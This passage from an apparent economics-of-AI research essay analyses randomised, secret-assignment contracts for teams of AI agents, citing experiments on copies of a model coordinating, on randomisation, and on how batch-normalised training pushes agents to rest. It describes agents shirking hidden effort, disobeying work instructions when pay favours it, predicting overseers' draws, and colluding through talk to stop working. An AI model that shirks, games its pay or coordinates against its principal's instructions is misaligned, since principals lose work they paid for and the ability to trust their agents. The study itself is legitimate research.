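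Copies of a model tend to agree even when they would be rewarded for differing. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of subjects open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. When matching answers earned a reward, copies of the same model matched 72 per cent of the time and humans 31 per cent. When different answers earned the reward, copies still matched 27 per cent of the time and humans 4 per cent. Pairing different models lowered both rates. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) likewise finds that identical reasoning helps when two copies should do the same thing and hurts when they should take different roles.

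Similarity helps a team of copies when their efforts are complements and everyone should work. It harms the team when efforts are substitutes and the payment makes work worthwhile for one copy only if the other rests, because both copies may leave the job to each other.

All these failures disappear when the principal supplies the random draw. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a private random number, and in all 768 answers the agents took part exactly when it was below one third. With secret assignments, the agents don't even need a random number, because they receive definite instructions. The difficulty of getting agents to randomise independently is therefore a problem for mixed equilibria, not for randomised contracts.

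The draw has to come from ordinary code. If the overseer is a language model that tries to pick a lone assignment 1 per cent of the time, it will probably never pick one. In Foster's test with a target of 1 per cent and no random number generator, five of the six models never chose the rare action, and the other chose it once in 480 replies. Without lone assignments there would be no bonuses, and agents that learn from their pay would stop working. The draw also must not depend on anything the agents can see, such as the task number, because they could learn to predict it.

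### Learning from rare bonuses

In the OR project with v = 348 and 1 per cent lone assignments, an obedient agent told to work earns 1.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 12.7. Under the fixed contract that keeps both agents working, mean pay is 13.4, with a standard deviation of about 1.2.

This is a financial risk for a vendor. After 1,000 instructions to work, it has spent 1,000 on effort and can expect to have earned about 1,230 in bonuses, but there is a 29 per cent chance that the bonuses have not yet covered the cost. If 10 per cent of assignments are lone ones, the chance is about 2 per cent. The guarantee that Dütting and colleagues proved for agents that learn does not apply, because it covers only fixed payments.

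Rare bonuses are a problem for an agent in training because most updates then favour resting. Suppose the trainer compares runs in batches of eight, and the agent was told to work in all eight but worked in four and rested in four. In 96 per cent of such batches, no run earns a bonus. The runs then differ only in the cost of effort, so the update pushes the agent towards resting. When a bonus does occur, it has to reverse the accumulated effect of these updates at once.

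If training uses plain averages of the scores, the agent eventually learns to work because the bonus is so large. But some common training methods divide the scores in each batch by their spread. One bonus among eight runs then has almost the same effect whether it is 130 or 13,000, and the agent learns to rest however much the principal pays. The fixed contract has a milder form of this problem, because all eight runs succeed in 69 per cent of its batches, and in those batches the runs without effort score slightly higher.

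The difficulty arises because bonuses are rare, but an overseer that trains its own agents does not need them to be rare. If the plans "both work", "only A works" and "only B works" are equally likely, a bonus of 2.68 is enough, and only 6 per cent of batches have no bonus. The agent then needs about 10 trials each of working and resting to tell which earns more, compared with 61 under the fixed contract and 770 with 1 per cent lone assignments. The agent learns faster with frequent lone assignments than under the fixed contract because its own effort determines much more of what it earns.

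Lone assignments normally reduce the project's expected value to the principal, but training projects may be exercises whose results nobody needs. The overseer could therefore use lone assignments often in training and rarely once the agents are in use, provided the agents no longer learn and do not reconsider their pay. Training scores also cost nothing to hand out, so the main advantage of a randomised contract, a lower wage bill, hardly matters in training, though it does matter to a principal that pays vendors.

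### No direct test

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have given AI agents both secret assignments and payments that depend on those assignments. The closest tests each lack an essential part of this design.

- The hazard game in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* has hidden effort and a team reward, but its payoffs are fixed and public.
- Sreenivas and Larson also let the principal learn. It tried 21 different shares over 3,000 rounds with a trained agent and settled close to the best one. That is about 143 rounds per share. A principal that tested a randomised contract with 1 per cent lone assignments for 143 rounds would see about three of them, far too few to judge it.
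- *CoopEval* (2026) offers language models a mediator, but this mediator acts on behalf of the players who delegate to it. It does not send private instructions that they could disobey.
- The agents in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment followed their private random numbers perfectly, but they had no effort to save by ignoring them.

A direct test could use the project with success probabilities of 1, 0.4 and 0, and the three equally likely plans. An agent that maximises its pay should follow an instruction to work if the bonus for working alone is 2.5, and disobey if it is 1.5. If it works at both, it is simply following instructions and the bonus is wasted. If the experimenter then lets the agents talk before they choose, those that respond to pay should stop working whenever they learn that both were told to work, at either bonus, while those that merely obey should keep working. With obedient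 agents, the principal would need neither secrecy nor a randomised contract.
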